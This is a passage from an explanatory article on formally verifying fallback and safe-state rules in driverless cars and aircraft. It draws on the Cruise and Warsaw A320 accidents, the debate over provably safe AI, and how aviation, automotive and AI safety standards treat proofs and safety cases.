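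A proof about one car would miss this problem. An engineer might assume in the formal model that staff reply within a minute, and tests on ordinary days would support that assumption. But the delay depends on how many other cars are sending requests, and a power cut makes them all send requests at once. The engineer would have to model the fleet and its staff as well as the car to find the failure.

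The harm in this case was mainly congestion, but a blocked street can also delay an ambulance. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had interfered with emergency responders before the 2023 crash, and thinks criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. A designer who responds only to the latest incident may therefore move the harm from one group to another.

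### Why no single safe state works everywhere

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A robot may be balancing, holding up a load or in contact with a person when it stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no response is safe for every machine in every situation. Refusing a command can also be unsafe, as the locked reversers in Warsaw show.

Zheng and colleagues build this into the safety property. They give each situation σ its own set of acceptable states, X_σ, and require that

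always (the situation is σ → the state is in X_σ)

"Stopped" may be in the set of safe states for a quiet street but not for a railway crossing. When the monitor cannot yet tell which situation applies, Zheng and colleagues recommend planning for every remaining possibility and choosing an action that leaves a safe way to continue in each. The table applies this idea to the first two accidents.

| Action | If the sensors are right | If the sensors are wrong |
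|---|---|---|
| Cruise car pulls over | side impact, so the lane is clear again | person underneath, so the car drags her |
| Cruise car stays put | side impact, so the lane stays blocked | person underneath, so rescuers can free her |
| A320 deploys its reversers | still in the air, so it may crash | on the runway, so it slows down |
| A320 keeps them locked | still in the air, so it flies normally | on the runway, so it may overrun |

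Staying put was tolerable in both situations for the Cruise car, but neither action was for the A320, so the only remedy there was better information. The flight recorder shows that some was available, with the height above ground at zero from the first contact and the nose wheel down three seconds later. But if any one of these signs could release the lock, a single faulty sensor could release it in the air.

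Designers often rank several safe states. Cruise had five levels for malfunctions, based on how well the car could still drive. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. With more serious faults, it returned to the depot, pulled over, or slowed down while avoiding places such as intersections. At the worst level, it stopped quickly in its lane. Before the crash, the car could drive perfectly well, so this ranking didn't help choose a safe state, and the choice depended on the surroundings instead.

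*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar ladder of fallbacks for robots whose planned actions all fail a safety check. The robot stops, backs up to a recent position where it had an acceptable action, plans again, or asks a person to take over. The guarantee assumes an accurate enough view of the free space around the robot and explicitly excludes blind spots. A person trapped under a vehicle may well be in a blind spot, and backing up could injure them in the same way as pulling over.

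### Testing the assumptions

A monitor that checked an assumption at run time ended the dragging in San Francisco. As the pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, the car's left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the other wheels. The car treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped. Without the monitor, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

This monitor succeeded because it used wheel sensors, whereas the collision software used tracking data that was already wrong. A monitor that reads the same data as the rule it protects is likely to fail when the rule does. Timing matters too, because the car did not detect the malfunction until 5.8 seconds after the impact and took another three seconds to stop. In a fleet like Waymo's, a monitor could compare the waiting time for remote staff with the limit assumed in the proof. The designers would still have to decide, preferably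 before a power cut, what a car should do when the wait exceeds that limit.

Other assumptions are easier to find on paper, especially for people who did not make them. Cruise employees discussing the crash internally used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" for what this scenario demanded of the car's tracking. Koopman thinks a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Ladkin, who read the A320 manual as an outsider, found ambiguous wording and several terms for the same concept.

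The ladder that Zhong and colleagues describe could also be misread. The robot tries each of four steps in order until one succeeds, and the first, a safe stop, is always available. If this rule is taken literally, the robot would never reach the other three. Zhong and colleagues presumably mean that a step succeeds only if the robot can then resume its task, but a programmer could implement either version, and a proof of the wrong one would still succeed.

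A solver can give reviewers specific scenarios to judge. The engineer gives each input a real value and a sensed value, lets the two values differ for one input at a time, and checks whether harm can follow. If only the lane reading in the simplified Cruise rule can be wrong, Z3 returns `unsat`, because a correctly sensed frontal impact keeps the car still. If only the impact reading can be wrong, Z3 returns a scenario in which a car in an inner lane pulls over with a person in front of it or underneath. Reviewers then only have to decide whether this could happen, which is easier than thinking of the scenario themselves.

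The solver varies only what the formal model contains. If the model omits the possibility of a person under the car, no query will reveal that case. Firefighters, remote operators and tow-truck drivers have seen what happens after real crashes, so they may notice omissions that the programmers and the solver would miss.

### How far can a proof reach into the world?

Some researchers hope to prove much more than the correctness of a small rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people can control powerful AI reliably only if they build it so that they can prove it meets its requirements. Its proposals include hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with such a proof.

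*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it does not. The three-mode car is a tiny example in which the table of rules is the world model, the seven-step promise is the safety specification and Z3 is the verifier.

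In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes that formal verification can work for serious threats from AI. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic description of the physical and social world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. A claim that an AI will cause no harm in the world would therefore be at best an approximation, however rigorous the proof.

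Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws behind everyday events are known, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and electronics, along with rules for safe design. Omohundro also rejected the objection that software in general cannot be verified, arguing that engineers can choose to build systems that are verifiable. Omohundro acknowledged that few engineers use formal methods today, but expected AI to prove theorems as well as human PhDs by 2026, so that proofs would take little work. Omohundro's stated goal was to secure software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, which was narrower than some readers had assumed, and Omohundro did not claim that anyone could prove a brain-like system safe.

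The forecast about proofs has come true, as Claude's theorems about 239 fuzz tests illustrate. The argument from physics is weaker. Others in the discussion objected that engineers cannot calculate a large object's behavior from fundamental laws, and instead use approximations that suit one application and correct them with measurements. Even perfect physics would not have prevented the three failures described here. Engineers understood how a shock absorber compresses, but they had not allowed for a landing so fast and uneven that one leg stayed extended for nine seconds.

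For a small fallback rule, much of this dispute does not matter. Its proof needs no theory of chemistry or society, only a short list of assumptions about its surroundings. For the three-mode car, these concern the strength of the brakes, the monitor's delay and how often the fallback runs. If the proof shows that the car always stops in time when all the assumptions hold, it can stop late only when at least one of them fails. Therefore

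P(late stop) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + P(A₃ fails)

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the three assumptions. If each fails in at most one of 100,000 faults, the car stops late in at most three of 100,000. This remains true even if the failures tend to occur together, for example on icy roads. Engineers can measure these rates, so for this part of the problem Omohundro's advice to design for verification is practical, and engineers who use the Simplex architecture already follow it.

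Dickson's objection applies fully to the step from "stopped" to "safe". That step depends on other drivers, rescue crews, the power grid and anyone lying in the road, and no proof can show that a designer has thought of them all. Engineers can still estimate how often such a step fails, but they have to think of the failure first, and Cruise made its estimate more than three weeks after the crash.

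## What safety standards accept as evidence

None of the main safety standards for aircraft, industrial equipment, cars or AI requires a company to prove its fallback rules correct. Proofs get the most explicit credit in aviation, where a company can use them in place of some required tests.

### Aviation: proofs in place of tests

Most makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable way to meet US regulations, but not the only one. DO-178C has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives. Cofer's *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) describes the aim as showing that the software implements its requirements and nothing else.

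The previous version mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that a company could argue for. Airbus did so for its A380, and *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) reports that persuading the authorities was not easy. A supplement, DO-333, now describes what evidence from formal methods should contain.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains how Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests, which run a single function on chosen inputs. An engineer writes down in logic what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs. A tool then tries to prove that the function's C code meets this description. Airbus replaced some of its tests this way for parts of the A400M, A380 and A350. It found that proofs took less effort overall than unit tests, mainly because engineers could easily rerun the proofs after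 a change. Most of the article's writers worked for aircraft manufacturers or toolmakers, so they had an interest in the method's success.

Gaps in test coverage can reveal missing tests, missing requirements or code that nobody asked for. Coverage makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 has four other checks:

- Engineers prove every requirement completely and justify every assumption.
- They show that the requirements specify an output for every input.
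- They show that no output depends on an input it should not depend on.
- They review the code for parts that correspond to no requirement.

The last check matters for fallback rules. If a programmer added the recovery rule to the three-mode car without documenting it, the proof that v = 0 whenever the mode is Stopped would still succeed, but a reviewer who compared the code with the requirements would notice the extra rule.

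Joyce, who belonged to the group that drafted DO-333, reports that the group found no practical way to combine proofs and tests when measuring coverage of a single component. A company that proves only half of a component's requirements may therefore save little testing. This favors small fallback rules, because engineers may be able to prove all of the requirements for a small rule.

### What a company must show about its proof

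*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the conditions in the draft supplement. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the company must justify all assumptions. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. An AI judge cannot meet this last condition, even if it has caught every violation so far.

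Reviewers also have to compare each formal statement with the original English requirement. The formal version may leave out detail only if everything it implies is true of the real system. Joyce gives the example of a power switch that input x turns on and input z turns off. A third input, y, can also turn it on. If an engineer deletes y from the formal model, the model implies that the power stays off after z until the next x, which is false. To leave out y safely, the engineer must write the model so that the power can come on at any time.

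Cofer describes this process at the manufacturer Rockwell Collins, for software that manages windows on a cockpit display. Engineers translated English requirements into 563 formal properties, and independent reviewers checked the translations. A model checker then found 98 errors in the designs, including a design with more than 10³⁷ states. The proofs covered the designs, and the company used conventional tests to check the source code generated from them.

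If nobody checks a tool's results independently, the company generally has to qualify the tool under another standard, DO-330. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on an SMT-based verifier, this means documenting what the tool should do and what its limits are, planning how to verify it, tracking its defects and controlling which version developers use. The company may have to qualify the tool again after each release that changes its capabilities. Research tools change often, and the Lean kernel bugs of July 2026 show that a company cannot always keep using an old version. A small proof checker should be easier to qualify than a large solver.

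Few formal tools had been qualified when NASA commissioned a study of the problem. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes simulated qualifications of two tools between 2014 and 2016. NASA published the work to help companies and regulators.

Even a complete proof does not replace tests on the real hardware. A proof about source code applies to the aircraft only if the compiler preserves the property. Airbus therefore analyzes the compiled code, and it still tests timing and how the software and hardware interact. Engineers can also prove properties of the compiled code, as Claude did for the 239 fuzz tests, but Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory even with such proofs.

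DO-178C starts from the system's requirements, and Joyce stresses that it is not a safety standard. A proof under DO-178C would therefore not have exposed the weakness in the Warsaw aircraft's braking logic, because the weakness was in the requirements. Other parts of aircraft certification have to establish that the requirements are safe.

### Industrial equipment and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For random hardware failures, each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. For example, a SIL 4 system that acts at most once a year should fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands. Software does not wear out, so the standard instead lists suitable software techniques for each level. It recommends formal methods at every level except the lowest, as *Towards a Framework for Certification of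 Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes, and most strongly at SIL 4. A company can use other techniques if it explains why.

ISO 26262 applies to electronic systems in road vehicles. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding, and depend on three scores for each hazard: how severe the harm would be (1 to 3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to assign the level, but adding the three scores gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D.

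Suppose a car might fail to brake behind a stationary vehicle, and this hazard has the highest scores for severity and frequency. If almost every driver would brake in time, the third score is 1 and the total is 8, which gives ASIL B. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so a cautious engineer would set the third score to 3, which gives ASIL D. For checking software, ISO 26262 makes no recommendation for or against formal verification at levels A and B, and recommends it at C and D. It recommends requirements-based tests more strongly than formal verification, at all four levels. Removing the driver therefore strengthens the case for a proof but does not make one compulsory.

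The standard was written for cars with drivers. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) point out in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* that it does not address problems specific to automated driving. They examined lane-change software under development at the Swedish company Zenuity. In some circumstances, the car could signal right, check the traffic on the right and then move left. A verification tool took less than a second to find a sequence of 43 events that led to this error.

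ISO 26262 essentially defines a safe state as a way of operating without unreasonable risk after a failure. The car must reach it before the fault can cause harm. If the three-mode car takes a step every 0.1 seconds and a fault becomes dangerous after one second, the seven steps in the proof take 0.7 seconds, which leaves 0.3 seconds for the monitor to report the fault.

The standard also covers only malfunctions. The Cruise dragging did not result from one, so it falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose design or sensors are inadequate for the situation.

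### Rules for AI

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback rule is therefore one option, and the article does not mention proving it correct. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU approval rules.

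The EU AI Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026, and AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses how AI fits into functional safety. Among other arrangements, it covers a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, much like the Simplex architecture. The report contains no requirements, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include them.

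| Document | Position on formal verification of software |
|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Accepted in place of some tests |
| IEC 61508 | Recommended from SIL 2, most strongly at SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Recommended at ASIL C and D |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned |

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A company can combine proofs, tests and expert judgment in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car is safe around pedestrians", and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate shapes for claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions.

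*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows where a proof fits in a safety case. It starts with a limit on how often accidents may happen. In its example, a car on urban roads at 50 kilometres per hour meets a pedestrian on the road once every 1,000 hours, and impacts below 10 kilometres per hour may happen at most once every 100,000 hours. At most one encounter in 100 may therefore end in such an impact.

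The engineers then prove, without using probabilities, that the car never hits anyone if the sensors, planner and brakes all behave as the formal model describes and pedestrians stay within assumed speed limits. They divide the permitted 1 percent among the three components. The car meets the limit as long as the probabilities that these components break their assumptions add up to no more than 1 percent. The same addition bounded the probability of a late stop for the three-mode car.

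The proof thus shows that if every part meets its requirement, the whole car meets its requirement too. Other evidence has to show that each part does so. Engineers can test much of the sensors' requirement on recorded drives and reuse those recordings after they change the planner. If the requirements were not divided by part, they might have to test the complete car again.

The 1 percent, however, does not include the chance that pedestrians behave differently than assumed. Krook and colleagues label their assumption about pedestrian behavior as lacking evidence and say it needs to be validated for the actual roads. If people sometimes run faster than the assumed limit, the real risk is higher than the sum suggests. The permitted risk also depends on impact speed. For impacts above 40 kilometres per hour, the same calculation allows only one impact in a million encounters, so a 1 percent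 chance of broken assumptions would be far too high, and those impacts need a separate argument. Krook and colleagues chose their component probabilities arbitrarily to illustrate the method, and say the method still needs case studies of complex systems.

A safety case for the three-mode car could rest on the following claims:

| Claim | Main support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After any fault reading in Nominal, the car is in Stopped within seven steps | Proof | Lean theorem, rechecked by a second checker |
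| The theorem states what the designers intended | Judgment | Independent review, helped by deliberately introduced defects |
| The controller's code matches the Lean rules | Tests | Comparison of all 726 cases, plus requests outside the permitted range |
| The monitor reports faults in time | Tests | Simulated faults on the real hardware |
| The fallback runs at every step | Tests | Timing measurements under heavy load |
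| Each braking step removes at least 2 units of speed | Tests | Brake trials on wet and icy roads |
| The list of possible faults is complete enough | Judgment | Hazard analysis and accident reports |
| Stopping is acceptable wherever the car may drive | Judgment | Advice from rescue crews, remote staff and road authorities |

Only one of the eight claims rests mainly on a proof, but the engineers can work out from the proof what to test. Suppose they want to show that the monitor, the timing and the brakes each fail in at most one in 100,000 faults. By the rule of three, each claim needs about 300,000 representative tests without a failure for 95 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence in all three claims together, each needs about 410,000 such tests, because any of the three results could be misleading.

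Engineers can simulate hundreds of thousands of faults, but they cannot run that many emergency stops on real roads. They could instead weaken the proof's assumption about the brakes. If each braking step removes only 1 unit of speed, the general Lean theorem still guarantees a stop within 12 steps. The designers would have to allow more stopping distance, but they could then support the claim about the brakes with a wide safety margin instead of so many trials.

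The last two claims still depend on judgment, and regulators should examine them most closely, because the accidents in Warsaw and San Francisco began with mistaken judgments of this kind. A safety case at least records who made each judgment and why. Krook's 2022 thesis adds that engineers can gather much of the evidence about a proof tool once, but must show for each new problem that the formal model is right.

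### What engineers say about using proofs

Engineers have long seen benefits in formal methods. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) is based on an online survey of 216 practitioners and researchers. Respondents intended to use formal methods more in industry, but rated their ease of use poorly. More experienced respondents were more likely to call the obstacles very difficult, which suggests that beginners underestimate them.

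The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods, by Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol, collected answers from 130 specialists, who most often blamed slow adoption on engineers' lack of training. People who have built careers on a method are likely to value it, and may attribute its limited use to others' lack of knowledge. Neither survey shows what a typical software engineer thinks, since people with no interest in formal methods had little reason to take part.

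*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) reports that few businesses were considering proofs under DO-333, because they expected high costs and needed either qualified tools or extra evidence about each result. The researchers instead used a formal tool to generate tests, which engineers could review and run like any others. The company therefore got some of the benefit of formal methods without asking a regulator to accept a proof.

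These surveys and reports date from before AI could write long proofs. The shortage of people who can write such proofs matters less now, but the work of qualifying tools and reviewing formal statements remains.
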